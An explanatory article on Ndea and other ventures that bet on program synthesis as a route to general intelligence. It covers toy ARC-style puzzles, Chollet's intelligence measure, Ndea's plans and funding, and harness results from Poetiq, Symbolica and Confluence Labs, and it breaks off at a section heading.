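# Ndea and other ventures that bet on program synthesis as the route to general intelligence

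## What program synthesis is and what the bet on it claims

Ndea is a small AI lab that the researcher François Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop announced in January 2025. Its goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the founders define as a system that can learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. The large labs pursue AGI mostly by training larger and larger neural networks with more and more compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a system. Chollet and Knoop expect that approach to fall short of AGI. They are betting instead on program synthesis, the automatic search for a program that meets a specification, with a neural network guiding the search. A few other companies and institutes have made related bets. In its launch statement, Ndea says that program synthesis matters as much as deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks)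 and rates its chance of success as "low, but not zero".

### One puzzle, worked through

Researchers have worked on program synthesis since the 1960s. At first they wrote the specification as a logical formula, looked for a proof that a correct output exists for every input, and extracted a program from that proof. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (Arnania, Kobaladze and Sanikidze, 2025) traces this approach back to Cordell Green's work of 1969. But writing a complete formula is often as hard as writing the program. A looser specification, and the one that matters for Ndea, is a handful of example inputs paired with the outputs they should give.

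Here is a small puzzle in the style of ARC-AGI, the benchmark series that Chollet began. Each digit stands for a colour, 0 stands for an empty cell, and a slash starts a new row.

| Pair | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 0 / 0 0 | 0 2 / 0 0 |
| 2 | 0 0 / 1 3 | 0 0 / 3 2 |
| 3 | 2 1 / 0 3 | 2 2 / 3 0 |

The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, 1 1 0 / 0 3 0 / 2 0 0.

A search needs a language to write its candidate programs in. Synthesis researchers use a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language whose built-in operations, or primitives, suit one kind of task. Five primitives will do here:

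- mirror: reflect the grid left to right
- flip: reflect the grid top to bottom
- turn: rotate the grid a quarter turn clockwise
- replace: change every 1 into a 2
- swap: change every 1 into a 2 and every 2 into a 1

A program is a sequence of these. The search starts with the shortest, and all five one-step programs fail on pair 1 because none of them both moves the coloured cell and changes its colour. Of the 25 two-step programs, eight reproduce pair 1. They combine mirror or turn with replace or swap, in either order. Pair 2 eliminates the four that contain turn, because a quarter turn would move the 1 into the top row. Pair 3 is the only one with a 2 in its input, and it eliminates the two remaining programs that contain swap, which would change that 2 to a 1. That leaves mirror and replace, which give the same result in either order. Run on the new grid, the program gives 0 2 2 / 0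 3 0 / 0 0 2. It works on a three-by-three grid, even though the three examples were two-by-two, because none of its steps depends on size.

Real systems share two features of this toy. With only the first two pairs, replace and swap would have fitted equally well in programs of equal length, so the search would have had to pick one arbitrarily. And whoever chose the five primitives had already solved a good part of the problem. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) sketched a similar solver for his benchmark: write a DSL, generate candidate programs that fit the examples (reusing pieces that helped on earlier tasks), choose among them by simplicity or likelihood, and run the best three. He considered the DSL the hard part. It would have to express every puzzle that a person could set using only basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry, and nobody can list those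 puzzles in advance.

### Searching for programs and fitting weights

A neural network, by contrast, is a very long formula whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Training measures how far the network's outputs are from the right ones, computes which direction to move each weight to shrink the error, moves every weight a small step that way, and repeats. This procedure, called gradient descent, needs the error to change smoothly as the weights change. The error doesn't change smoothly from one program to another, because no small adjustment turns mirror into flip, and a program with one wrong step can produce a grid that is wrong everywhere.

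The two methods also have different limits, according to *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, 2024). A network needs training examples that cover its problem densely. Program search can work from very few examples, but the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. The toy DSL allows 25 two-step programs and almost ten million ten-step programs. A network trained from scratch on the three pairs would have twelve output cells to learn from, and many settings of its weights would reproduce those cells while giving different outputs for the new grid. This is why a group at MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory, recasts machine-learning problems as program synthesis in fields such as linguistics and computer-aided design, where data can be scarce or expensive.

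Guided search combines the two by having a trained neural network rank the candidates, so that the search can try the most likely ones first. *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, by the computer scientist Swarat Chaudhuri, describes a network that learns from a corpus of programming tasks to assign probabilities to programs, which a combinatorial search then uses. For the toy puzzle, a network trained on thousands of similar puzzles could rank replace and swap near the top at once, since colour 1 vanishes from every output. The search still checks programs exactly against the examples, so bad guidance makes it slower but cannot make it accept a program that fails an example.

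Guidance can also come while a program is being built. The system runs the unfinished program, compares the resulting grid with the target and uses the comparison to pick the next primitive. *Towards Efficient Neurally-Guided Program Induction for ARC-AGI* (2024) warns that how similar two grids are depends on the DSL, because grids that are one step apart in one DSL may be many steps apart in another.

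In Microsoft's *Neural-Guided Deductive Search*, the guided system ran 67% faster than the company's existing synthesizer, and up to twelve times faster on some tasks, at the same accuracy. That is useful, but in a language with five primitives, a twelvefold speed-up extends the search by only one to two program steps. Ndea needs stronger guidance, from a network that discards most of the options at every step, so that the savings multiply as programs get longer.

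This kind of program search is a form of induction, in which the system infers an explicit rule, here a program, and runs it. In transduction, a network takes in the three pairs and the new grid and writes out the answer directly, without an explicit rule. An inductive solver can run its program on the examples and discard it if it fails, which a transductive solver can't do because it has no separate rule to test.

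### Skill-acquisition efficiency and ARC-AGI

Chollet's preference for learning from few examples rests on a definition of intelligence. In the 2019 paper he argued that skill at a task proves little, because a developer can buy any amount of it with enough built-in knowledge or enough training data. What counts is skill-acquisition efficiency, or how little prior knowledge and experience a system needs to become skilled at something new. He made this precise with algorithmic information theory, in which H(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x, and H(x | y) is the same length when y comes for free. Let S be the shortest program that solves a task, A the system before training, A_t the system at training step t, and T the shortest program that does perfectly on the training examples. Then, for one task:

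```
priors      = [H(S) - H(S | A)] / H(S)
experience  = sum over t of [H(S | A_t) - H(S | A_t, data_t)] / H(S)
difficulty  = H(S | T, A) / H(S)
score       = skill x difficulty / (priors + experience)
```

Priors are the share of the solution that the system starts with, which would include the five primitives of the toy DSL. Experience is the share that the training data supply, counting only relevant information that is new to the system. Difficulty (short for "generalization difficulty") is the share that someone would still lack if they had both the untrained system and the program that performs best in training. Chollet averages the score over the possible courses of training and over a chosen set of tasks, weighted by how much each task matters. If a developer builds the whole solution into the system, difficulty falls to zero and so does the score, however well the system performs.

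*PotARCin* (2026), an evaluation of how well models acquire such rules, describes a puzzle's example pairs as the experience and the inferred rule as the skill.

The formula does not account for compute. A solver that tests a hundred million programs against three examples gets the same score as one that tests ten. Chollet noted that efficiency in computation, time and energy could be added, but left them out because he thought efficiency in using information was a more useful target for research. By 2024 he had taken a stronger position, arguing with Knoop that brute-force search does not demonstrate intelligence at all. The omission matters in practice, since *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmark, reports that some systems with similar accuracy differ in efficiency by more than a factor of 1,000.

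Others dispute the definition itself. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, accepts that efficient skill acquisition is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues more sharply that the definition is tied to one class of abstract puzzle, so a test built on it may measure aptitude for those puzzles. Chollet had conceded much of this at the outset. He presented his definition as one useful option among many, and wrote that nobody had yet established whether success on his benchmark predicts success at anything else.

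No algorithm can compute H in general, so the benchmark stands in for the formula in practice. ARC-AGI-1, published with the 2019 paper, consists of coloured-grid puzzles like the toy one but up to 30 cells on a side, each with its own rule and about three example pairs. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the format, but its puzzles combine several interacting rules and were designed to resist brute-force program search (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC-AGI-2*, 2025). ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, drops the example pairs. A system enters a small turn-based game without instructions and has to discover by acting what the controls do and how to win. The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with humans, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Knoop and Chollet co-founded. Internal reasoning steps do not count as actions, so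 here too a system can use compute freely.

### Two claims inside one bet

In its launch statement, Ndea argues that AI needs a new paradigm, then adds, "The good news is that we know what it is: program synthesis." These two claims need separate evidence.

The first claim is that general intelligence requires program synthesis. To be testable, this must mean that a generally intelligent system has to search for explicit, discrete programs in addition to adjusting continuous weights. In the broader vocabulary of Chollet's 2019 paper, a training algorithm that outputs a game-playing network is already an "intelligent system" generating a "skill program". Every learning machine would then synthesize programs, and the claim would be trivial.

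The other claim is that frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day, is currently at an insight bottleneck. This means that the new ideas the field could obtain in a given period would raise frontier capability more than the extra compute it could obtain in that period. At a compute bottleneck, the extra compute would raise capability more. Which bottleneck the field faces may change as chips become cheaper or ideas spread.

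Even if progress depends on a new insight, that insight need not be program synthesis. Between 2020 and early 2024 developers scaled up their base language models more than 10,000-fold, yet Chollet and colleagues report that the best results on ARC-AGI-1 stayed far below human level. *ARC-AGI-3* attributes the later improvement to test-time reasoning, in which a model works through a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. This was a new idea, but it involved no hand-written domain-specific language. The next insight could just as well be a method for learning continually after training, which is one of six ingredients of general intelligence on a list by Steinbauer and colleagues that the survey of ARC-AGI work discusses.

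When OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did well on ARC-AGI-1 at the end of 2024, Chollet suggested that it was in effect searching for programs written in natural language. The programmer Simon Willison quotes this explanation, which Chollet himself called speculation. If he was right, o3's result supports the importance of program search, but only in a broad sense of the term, and in that sense the large laboratories are already doing it.

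The o3 episode also illustrates the opposite case, in which program search matters but compute is still the constraint. OpenAI ran the model in two settings, and the larger, with roughly 172 times the compute, scored about nine percentage points higher on the public puzzles. Ryan Greenblatt had earlier found the same pattern with ordinary code. He had a language model write 2,048 candidate programs per puzzle, kept those that reproduced the examples, and found that accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of candidates. Knoop and Chollet estimated that beating the benchmark this way would take more than 100 million programs per puzzle, which they thought a large enough data centre could manage. If nobody finds a much better way to guide the search, program synthesis could be indispensable and whoever owned the most chips would still win.

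Ndea's launch statement likens program synthesis in 2025 to deep learning around 2012, but the comparison fits poorly with Ndea's bet. Chollet attributes deep learning's breakthroughs in the 2010s largely to the falling cost of compute, as The Decoder reports in *François Chollet on the end of scaling*. If program synthesis follows the same course, its founding ideas will need a great deal of hardware before they produce breakthroughs.

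A small laboratory with little compute needs both claims to be true, and needs to find the missing method before larger rivals do. Knoop stated this hope most strongly in October 2024, when he said that a model of 7 billion weights (small for the time) and fewer than 10,000 lines of code could beat ARC-AGI, and that an outsider would find the solution. He argued that the benchmark had remained unbeaten for five years while models grew. That was reasonable evidence in 2024 that progress was limited by a missing insight, but it does little to show whether that insight was program synthesis.

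The criticism of deep learning behind the bet has also narrowed since then. In 2024 Chollet held that language models could not adapt to even slight novelty. The 2026 paper on ARC-AGI-3, from the foundation he co-founded, acknowledges that reasoning models do adapt to new problems, but says they work well only where the underlying model has enough knowledge of the field and answers can be checked exactly. More data and compute might plausibly reduce that limitation.

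Five kinds of evidence bear on the two claims. The ventures' record can show whether any of them has made guided search work on a modest budget. Theory addresses why short programs should generalise and how fast the compute needed to find them grows. Controlled experiments can compare program search with direct prediction on the same examples, which makes them the closest thing to a test of the necessity claim. Benchmark contests that cap compute, compared with results obtained without a cap, indicate how much ideas can achieve when hardware is scarce. Statistical studies of AI progress try to separate the contribution of compute from that of better methods, so they bear only on the bottleneck claim.

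## Ndea from its founding in January 2025 to the end of 2026

Ndea's founders have talked freely about why they started the company and what they hope to build, but they have said much less about how their method works and even less about results.

### From Google to Y Combinator

Chollet worked at Google for nearly ten years and was best known for Keras, a software library that makes neural networks easier to build. In an August 2024 talk, summarised in *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, he argued that large language models could not scale to general intelligence. That October he and Knoop finished a tour of more than a dozen American universities with an online event, where they set out their plan for combining deep learning with program search. Ndea's account on X dates from the same month. According to VoiceRank, Chollet revealed in an interview about the 2024 ARC Prize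 that he had left Google to set up a program synthesis laboratory.

Ndea launched publicly on 15 January 2025. Knoop had co-founded Zapier, whose software automates office work, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that he gave up his post as Zapier's head of AI.

The name Ndea is "idea" with an n in place of the i. It also refers to two Greek words, *ennoia* (intuitive understanding) and *dianoia* (logical reasoning), which match the neural and symbolic halves of Ndea's method.

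Beyond building AGI, the founders want to create what Ndea calls on its website "a factory for rapid scientific advancement", which would invent new ideas and commercialise them. They hope to fit the next hundred years of science into 50, or perhaps 10. They mention drug discovery, sustainable energy and robotics as fields that would benefit, but do not commit to starting in any, so outsiders have no early product or narrow scientific goal by which to judge progress.

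A year after the launch, Ndea joined the Winter 2026 batch of Y Combinator, an accelerator that invests in start-ups and coaches them. Its Y Combinator profile, *Ndea*, lists 2024 as the founding year and a team of 15.

Ndea's funding is uncertain. All Global News' *François Chollet Launches New AI Lab Focused on AGI* reported at the launch that the company had not revealed whether it had outside investors. NeuronFeed, a company-profile site, says Ndea raised roughly $43 million at its founding. Another profile, *Ndea*, updated in April 2026, gives the same sum but links it to the Y Combinator batch a year later. Neither the company's website nor its Y Combinator profile gives a figure, and the two profiles that do may agree only because they copied the same source.

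If the figure is right, it would pay for years of research by a small team, but not for training a frontier model. If 15 people each cost $500,000 a year, or $7.5 million in total, the money would last between five and six years, with nothing left for compute.

### The 2025 plan: a library and a guide

Chollet described the original plan in detail in a talk at AI Startup School in San Francisco, which PodRocket's *François Chollet* dates to 16 June 2025. According to The Decoder, he distinguished two kinds of abstraction. One is noticing that things look alike, which neural networks do well. The other is noticing that things share a structure even though they look different, as when a programmer sees that two unrelated jobs need the same sorting routine. Chollet thinks intelligence requires both.

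His proposed system would work like a programmer with a large collection of reusable code. It would use deep learning to extract useful program pieces from very large datasets and store them in a library. For each new problem, a guided search would assemble a program from these pieces. Any useful new piece would go into the library, making later problems easier.

The toy puzzle from the previous section shows how a library can shrink or enlarge the search. Suppose the system stores "mirror, then replace" as a sixth primitive. A ten-step program that uses this pair three times now takes seven steps. The enlarged language has about 280,000 seven-step programs, compared with almost ten million ten-step programs in the old one, so the search becomes about 35 times smaller. But if the solution takes ten steps and never uses the pair, the search has to cover about 60 million programs, six times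 as many as before.

A growing library would slow the search unless the guiding network learned which entries to ignore. With 1,000 entries, there are a billion three-step programs. If the network can narrow the choice to ten entries at each step, only 1,000 remain.

The network has to recognise which entries suit a problem unlike those it trained on, and Chollet's main criticism of neural networks is that they cope badly with unfamiliar problems. Rough guidance may be enough, though. The search checks every finished program against the examples, so the network only needs to put the right entry somewhere in its top ten. Ndea's plan depends on whether networks can do even this on new kinds of problem, which is an empirical question.

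Ndea emphasizes learning each new task from a handful of examples, but its system would first have to extract a library from very large datasets. Chollet's 2019 formula for intelligence counts the library as prior knowledge, which lowers the score. His system would therefore do well on his own measure only if a modest library helped with a very wide range of tasks.

### The 2026 plan: symbolic descent

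By the spring of 2026, Chollet was describing the project in more ambitious terms. On 27 March, Y Combinator announced an episode of its Lightcone podcast about his work, *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI*. In a quotation from the episode that Ndea later posted, he said, "We are trying to build a new branch of machine learning." He described it as an alternative to deep learning and called its central method symbolic descent.

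Ndea wants to replace the neural network with a symbolic model, meaning a compact program or set of explicit rules, and to find that model by symbolic descent instead of gradient descent. Summify's *François Chollet*, an automated summary of the episode, describes the aim as finding the shortest symbolic model that explains the data. This follows the minimum description length principle, under which the best model is the one that makes the model and the data together shortest to write down. Chollet expects such models to need less training data and less compute to run, and to generalise better.

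Chollet wants Ndea to change the underlying way that models learn, rather than build a better coding assistant by adding software to large language models.

The public descriptions do not explain how symbolic descent chooses its next step. The name suggests a method that starts with a poor model and improves it through small changes. Ndea may be doing something quite different, but in the toy puzzle such a method could start with an empty program, which copies its input, and count how many of the twelve cells in the three example outputs are wrong. It could then add each primitive in turn and count again.

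| Program | Wrong cells out of 12 |
|---|---|
| empty | 7 |
| mirror | 3 |
| turn | 5 |
| replace | 6 |
| swap | 7 |
| flip | 10 |

Mirror gives the fewest errors, so the search keeps it and tries each primitive as a second step. Adding replace as the second step removes the last three errors. The search has tested ten programs after the empty one, while testing every program of one or two steps would take 30 tests.

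In the same language, the same procedure fails on a puzzle whose only example turns 3 0 / 0 4 into 4 0 / 0 3. The empty program gets two cells wrong. Mirror, flip and turn each get all four wrong, while replace and swap change nothing because the grid contains no 1 or 2. Since no single step helps, the search stops at the empty program, even though mirror followed by flip solves the puzzle.

This problem affects large neural networks less, because with millions of weights there is usually a small adjustment that reduces the error. Symbolic descent would need another way out, such as making larger changes, using a network that predicts when a step that looks bad will help later, or drawing on a library that already contains the half turn as a single operation. The last two would bring back the guide and the library from the 2025 plan.

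Researchers elsewhere have tried keeping gradient descent and adapting the programs to it. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) introduces a system that learns its own discrete symbols and a neural interpreter that runs them, so training can send error signals through the whole program. The interpreter cannot yet handle conditional branches or operations with a variable parameter, such as "add k".

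Chollet's description of an alternative to deep learning seems to conflict with Ndea's launch statement, which gave deep learning and program synthesis equal importance. Other evidence suggests that Ndea's plan changed less than its public description of the plan. In February 2026 Ndea advertised a "Search Guidance" job for people with experience using deep learning or reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward) to direct searches. In June its profile on X still described the work as program synthesis guided by deep learning. Extruct, another company directory, reports that Ndea calls its work "symbolic learning and guided program synthesis". Most likely, Ndea wants the finished model to be symbolic but still uses neural networks to help find it.

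Ndea has not publicly said what language the models are written in, or whether people design that language or the system learns it. It has also not explained how the method would handle photographs or speech, where no short program fits the data exactly, or how the compute needed grows as the models get longer. The compute question matters most, since Ndea would lose a contest decided by hardware.

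### The founders' odds and dates

The founders have always presented Ndea as a long shot. The company's website describes the chance of success as "low, but not zero", and The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI* quotes Chollet as seeing "a small but real chance" of a breakthrough. He defined that as AI that learns at least as efficiently as people and keeps improving with no bottleneck in sight.

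In 2026, an automated summary from Summify put the chance that Ndea's approach succeeds at around 10 to 15%, without making clear what counts as success or by when. The summary repeatedly misspells the company's name as "NDIA" and is a poor source for a precise figure. The estimate is at least compatible with what the founders said at the launch, and it is optimistic for a company of 15 people trying to build AGI.

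According to the same summary, Chollet thinks AGI could arrive as early as 2030, around the time of the sixth or seventh version of ARC-AGI. Y Combinator titled the episode's opening chapter "AGI by 2030?", which supports the date but doesn't show how confident he was.

If Chollet believes that AGI will probably arrive by 2030 and that Ndea has a 10 to 15% chance of success, he must expect somebody else to get there first. That is consistent with his view of program synthesis, since Ndea's launch statement says every frontier lab is starting to explore the technique. It is harder to reconcile with the case for a small lab, which has to find the method before its larger rivals do.

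Chollet also suggested in the podcast that AGI might turn out to be a codebase of under 10,000 lines that operates on a large knowledge base. This goes beyond Knoop's 2024 claim, which concerned only beating the benchmark. The line count leaves out the knowledge base, which could take a great deal of data and compute to fill, so the complete system might not be small or cheap even if Chollet is right about the code.

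### What Ndea has made public

Most of Ndea's public output consists of conversations about other people's research. The company produces a podcast called *Abstract Synthesis*, and in February 2026 Ndea counted eight episodes so far. Its posts from mid-January to mid-June 2026 announced these interviews:

| Date in 2026 | Guest | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 19 January | a doctoral researcher at TU Darmstadt | programs that call on an image-reading model for perception |
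| 26 January | a member of Kevin Ellis's laboratory at Cornell | models of an environment made from many small programs |
| 2 February | Céline Hocquette of Ndea | relational decomposition |
| 3 March | a researcher at Microsoft | spreadsheet-style synthesis combined with the language model GPT-3 |
| 7 April | Kevin Ellis of Cornell | DreamCoder, a system that builds its own library |
| 27 May | a professor at the University of Wisconsin | synthesis of recursive programs |
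| mid-June | Stephen Muggleton of Imperial College London | inductive logic programming |

The podcast's subjects match Ndea's public plans. DreamCoder's library learning resembles the growing library in Chollet's 2025 talk, and the Microsoft work uses a symbolic method for structure and a language model for meaning. But the interviews show only what interests the laboratory, and a podcast that features leading researchers is also a good way to recruit.

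Hocquette's episode comes closest to a technical publication by Ndea, because the company introduced her as one of its researchers. She specialises in inductive logic programming, which expresses examples as logical facts and searches for rules that connect them. For the toy puzzle, one fact could record that the top left input cell has colour 1, and a rule could derive the colour of each output cell from the input cell opposite it. Ndea presented her method as a way to make such systems more efficient without giving them specialised knowledge of the problem. But *Relational decomposition for program synthesis* (2024) predates Ndea's launch and acknowledges the computing facility at the University of Southampton. It indicates the skills that Ndea hires for, but not what the company has achieved since.

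Neither the website nor the posts from the first half of 2026 announce a paper on symbolic descent, a benchmark score, released code or a demonstration of a working system. By mid-June, 17 months after the launch, outsiders had nothing they could use to test whether the method works.

### Reasons for staying quiet

A laboratory like Ndea can have good reasons to keep its results private. If its main asset is an idea, publishing it would help companies that have more compute and are already interested in program synthesis. The work may also need long preparation. Chollet wants to rebuild the whole machine-learning stack, including the kind of model, the training method and the surrounding tools, and Y Combinator titled one chapter of the podcast "Building Ndea: From Idea to Compounding Research Stack". A team that spends two years building tools may have little to show until they are ready.

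Ndea promises models that learn from little data and run cheaply, so it should be able to afford small demonstrations, which makes its silence about its results harder to excuse. It could also publish a score without publishing the algorithm, as commercial laboratories routinely do. The founders give interviews and the company runs a podcast, so its restraint applies mainly to its own results.

In February 2026, 13 months after its launch, Ndea was still advertising for staff to work on guiding the search, the hardest part of its 2025 plan. The advertisement suggests that the problem was unsolved, but Ndea would also have wanted more people working on it if it had found a promising method.

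A rough calculation with guessed inputs suggests that the silence is mildly bad news but far from decisive. It starts from a 12.5% chance of success, the middle of the range reported from the podcast. It assumes that a laboratory would have shown nothing by this stage 50% of the time if its method will eventually succeed, and 90% of the time if its method will fail. The silence then lowers the chance of success to about 7%. If successful laboratories are more secretive and stay quiet 80% of the time, the chance falls only to about 11%.

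### Founders who also run the benchmark

The ARC Prize would be an obvious place for Ndea to show results, but this is awkward because Ndea's founders, Chollet and Knoop, also helped to found the organisation that sets the tests, and their company would benefit from passing them. Chollet lists himself on his website as co-founder of both organisations. McKay reports in *François Chollet Launches Ndea, a New AI Lab Focused on AGI* that he and Knoop turned the ARC Prize from a $1 million competition into a non-profit in the week before Ndea's launch.

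A high score for Ndea would be weaker evidence than the same score for an unrelated laboratory, because Chollet knows how the puzzles are made and which abstractions they rely on. Some of that knowledge could enter Ndea's system unintentionally. Under his own definition of intelligence, such knowledge counts against a system, but outsiders would struggle to measure it.

The benchmark may also suit program synthesis unusually well. Each puzzle in the first two versions of ARC-AGI has an exact rule that a program can, in principle, express. Many scientific problems involve noisy measurements and unobserved causes, so a system could do very well on ARC-AGI and still be little use for drug discovery, one of the fields Ndea hopes to help.

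The two roles also give the founders a financial reason to emphasise the failures of rival systems. Their record so far is somewhat reassuring. When OpenAI's o3 did well on ARC-AGI-1 shortly before Ndea's launch, Chollet publicly acknowledged an important advance but said the model fell short of general intelligence. Knoop also has a financial interest in rival systems, since The Decoder lists Cognition, which makes coding agents, among his investments.

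Publicity for the two organisations also overlaps. The podcast in which Chollet introduced symbolic descent also promoted ARC-AGI-3, a test he had designed and was now promoting an approach to passing. Y Combinator, which produced the podcast, was one of Ndea's backers and had accepted it into its programme. Ndea could avoid most of these doubts by reporting results on problems that neither founder had designed, with outsiders holding the hidden answers.

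## Other companies and institutes that bet on program search

While Ndea has been building its own learning method, other companies have reached high scores on ARC-AGI with a quicker approach. Poetiq, Symbolica and Confluence Labs each have an existing large language model write a program for a puzzle, run the program on the example pairs and ask the model to repair whatever fails. ARC Prize (2025) calls this a refinement loop in its review of that year's contest. The code around the model, which engineers call a harness, shows the model the puzzle, runs its programs and keeps notes between attempts.

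In the toy puzzle, the model would guess from the three pairs that the rule mirrors the grid and turns each 1 into a 2, and write this as a short Python function. Running the function on the pairs would confirm the guess. Nobody has to design a DSL by choosing five primitives in advance, because the model can write any operation that Python allows. The knowledge that replaces the DSL comes from a network that a large laboratory spent heavily to train.

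When a venture builds a harness around a large model, a good score shows that program search adds something to the model, but not that program search could work without it. A venture with its own learner could show that program search works without a large model, but its system would lack most of what large models already know.

### Poetiq

Shumeet Baluja and Ian Fischer, two former Google DeepMind researchers, founded Poetiq in June 2025. Its funding announcement (Poetiq, 2026) describes a team of six and a seed round of $45.8 million, close to the amount that company directories report for Ndea. Y Combinator, which also invested in Ndea, took part in the round.

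Poetiq runs one loop inside another. In the outer loop, a client supplies a problem and a few hundred examples, and Poetiq's "meta-system" generates an agent and repeatedly revises it to make it more accurate and cheaper. Fischer described these agents to the news outlet Puck as "code, prompts, and data sitting on top of one or more language models". The inner loop runs whenever an agent gets a task. According to SiliconANGLE's *Poetiq nabs $45.8M in seed funding for its LLM-enhancing ‘meta-system’* (2026), the agent produces a possible answer, collects feedback, has the language model improve the answer, and stops once it determines that it has enough information. On ARC puzzles, the answer is a Python program, the feedback comes from running it on the example pairs, and the system combines the results of several agents working in parallel.

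Of the three companies, only Poetiq has a score that ARC Prize has verified. The test used the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize doesn't publish these puzzles, but it has to send them to commercial models to test them. Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 31% on its own at $0.81 a puzzle, and 54% with Poetiq's harness at $31 a puzzle, 38 times the cost.

Poetiq says it beat Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google's mode for longer reasoning and the previous leader, at half the cost per puzzle. This is modest evidence for an insight bottleneck, since six people with a better way to use a model got better results than Google had with extra computation. Knoop's view in ARC Prize's review was more mixed. He thought the remaining accuracy gap on the first two versions of ARC-AGI was mainly an engineering problem, while the efficiency gap still needed new ideas.

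Within days, OpenAI released GPT-5.2. Poetiq ran the new model in its harness and reported 75% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which The Decoder compared with an average of 60% for human test-takers. ARC Prize's verified figure is still the one for Gemini 3 Pro.

Baluja says the outer loop produced the specialised ARC agents "in a matter of hours". If that is right, the general part of Poetiq's work is the system that writes harnesses, which could produce a new one for each kind of problem. But ARC Prize tested only the finished ARC solver. One could test whether the system works more generally by giving it an unfamiliar kind of problem and a fixed number of hours.

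Poetiq's founders share some of Chollet's doubts about language models, though everything the company has shown runs on them. Baluja calls the models "impressive databases" and thinks they are poor tools for deep reasoning. Poetiq claims to be on the fastest path to AGI.

### Symbolica

Symbolica develops Agentica, an open-source framework for AI agents. Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026) describes a solver of 350 lines of Python, which works as follows:

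1. The harness opens a Python session and puts the example pairs and the test inputs into it. The session stays open, so whatever the model defines remains available later.
2. The model writes a function that turns an input grid into an output grid, and runs it on the examples.
3. A scoring function returns a number for how close each result comes to the target, and the model revises its code.
4. If it wants help, the model can start up to nine more agents, passing each only the data it needs. They might test rival rules or study single examples.
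5. The model hands back one function and an explanation of how it works.

The harness makes two attempts at each puzzle, and the benchmark gives credit if either is right. The score in step 3 serves the same purpose as the count of wrong cells in the toy version of symbolic descent. The toy method had to try every primitive to find its next step, whereas a language model can use the mismatch to propose a possible cause.

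Symbolica ran this harness with three models on the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The last column below gives the share of each model's failures that the harness removed.

| Model | Alone | Cost per puzzle | With harness | Cost per puzzle | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.15% | $1.37 | 49.58% | $10.40 | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.33% | $2.05 | 70.27% | $5.03 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.03% | $3.81 | 85.28% | $6.94 | 30% |

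Symbolica's chart compares GPT-5.2 with a baseline of 59.81%, but that baseline covers only 107 of the 120 puzzles. The costs for the two Claude models with the harness depend on an assumption about how much repeated text Anthropic would bill at a discount.

The harness removes about a third of the failures whichever model it runs on. Poetiq's harness also removed 33% of Gemini 3 Pro's failures on the semi-private set. Replacing Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6 removed 71% of the failures without any harness, although the newer model was also allowed more reasoning. On these figures, adding program search to a language model helps, but using a better model helps more.

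Most of the gain seems to come from letting the model write and run code, not from the extra agents. Symbolica cites another harness for GPT-5.2 that also keeps a Python session open but cannot start new agents. It scored 68.33%, solving about two fewer puzzles out of 120 than Symbolica's solver. With Opus 4.6, Symbolica's solver used an average of only 2.6 agents per attempt.

Symbolica also points out a weakness in the benchmark as a measure of program synthesis. Some puzzles have more than one test input, and the score counts correct output grids, so two different programs can each earn part of the credit for one puzzle. A stricter count, which Symbolica left for later work, would include only puzzles that a single program solved completely.

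On the day ARC-AGI-3 came out, Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported a score of 36.08% on the benchmark's 25 public games, at a total cost of $1,005, and labelled the result unverified. The agent passed 113 of 182 levels (62%) and finished seven games. Its score is lower than the share of levels it passed because ARC-AGI-3 divides the number of actions a strong human needed by the number the system took and squares the result, so a system that takes twice as many actions as the human gets a quarter of the credit. Later levels also count for more.

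Symbolica compared this result with 0.25% for Opus 4.6 alone, at a cost of $8,900. On those figures the harness scored 144 times as much for about a ninth of the money, but the two scores probably come from different games. Symbolica's chart labels both as public-set results, but ARC Prize has said that it never puts public-set scores on its official leaderboard, so the 0.25% most likely comes from the 55 semi-private games. The official test also gave the model no tools and only a five-sentence prompt, which told it to win but gave no advice on how to play. The gap therefore reflects program search, memory, better instructions and probably a different set of games.

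### Confluence Labs

Confluence Labs is a two-person company from Y Combinator's Winter 2026 batch, which also included Ndea. Its founders, Brent Burdick and Niranjan Baskaran, describe their method on Y Combinator's *Confluence Labs* page as program synthesis driven by language models. The model writes code for the transformation in each puzzle. The harness is designed to present the puzzle in the form most like the model's training data, let the model keep building on its earlier work over a long period, and give it an exact criterion for a solution and a way to measure progress.

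Confluence Labs reports a score of 97.9% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at a cost of $11.77 per puzzle. The company has published its solver, so others can rerun it.

The first principle is in tension with Chollet's idea of intelligence. He wants systems that can handle problems unlike any they have seen, and Confluence gets its score partly by making new problems look familiar. That is good engineering, and people may handle many new problems the same way. But it works only when the model already knows something similar enough, and it may know little about the new molecules, materials and physics that the company hopes to work on. Confluence proposes to combine language models with "discrete modeling" in those fields and to have AI choose the most informative experiments, but it has not published results there.

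ARC Prize has not verified the 97.9% score. Running all 120 public puzzles would cost about $1,400, well under ARC Prize's limit of $10,000 per run. Its rules require a submission's public and semi-private scores on ARC-AGI-2 to agree within three percentage points, so Confluence would need about 95% on the hidden puzzles. The foundation chooses only a few submissions to check, so the lack of verification is weak evidence about whether the result would hold up.

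### The dispute over fitting a harness to the test

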